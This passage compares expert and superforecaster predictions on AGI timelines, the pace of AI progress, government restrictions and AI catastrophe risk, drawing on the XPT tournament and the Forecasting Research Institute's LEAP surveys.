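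A longer comparison supports the same conclusion. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date, if it happens, was 2047, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then. The questions use different judges and definitions, but the forecast for 2100 is almost unchanged while the chance by mid-century has about doubled. LEAP's experts had a median date of 2050.

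LEAP's first survey asked what panelists would say in 2030 about whether progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the average answer for "rapid" as a 23% chance. The institute later revised its account after readers objected that it had treated a prediction about the panel as a prediction about the world (see the comments on *Introducing LEAP*). Someone certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" may think it impossible that most of them will. The AGI dates raise a similar problem, because a panel could take years to agree that AGI has arrived.

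The superforecasters are still mostly optimistic about AI after changing their minds about speed. In the spring survey, 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. They also seem to expect governments to respond. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting a first release because the models were already out.

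The same survey suggests how much estimates of danger depend on the expected speed of AI progress. The median expert put the chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the XPT as the death of at least 10% of humanity, at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures are close to the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% and the XPT AI experts' 12%. The match may be a coincidence, and the participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about danger even though they agreed that powerful AI was likely this century. But rapid progress by 2030 is a much stronger condition than powerful AI by 2100, because it leaves societies less time to adapt.

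Without either condition, LEAP's experts put the risk of such a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The XPT's AI experts had put it at 0.35% and 5%. LEAP's lower figure for 2050 came after four years of faster progress than most forecasters had expected, so the drop is probably due more to whom the organisers recruited than to any new confidence about AI.
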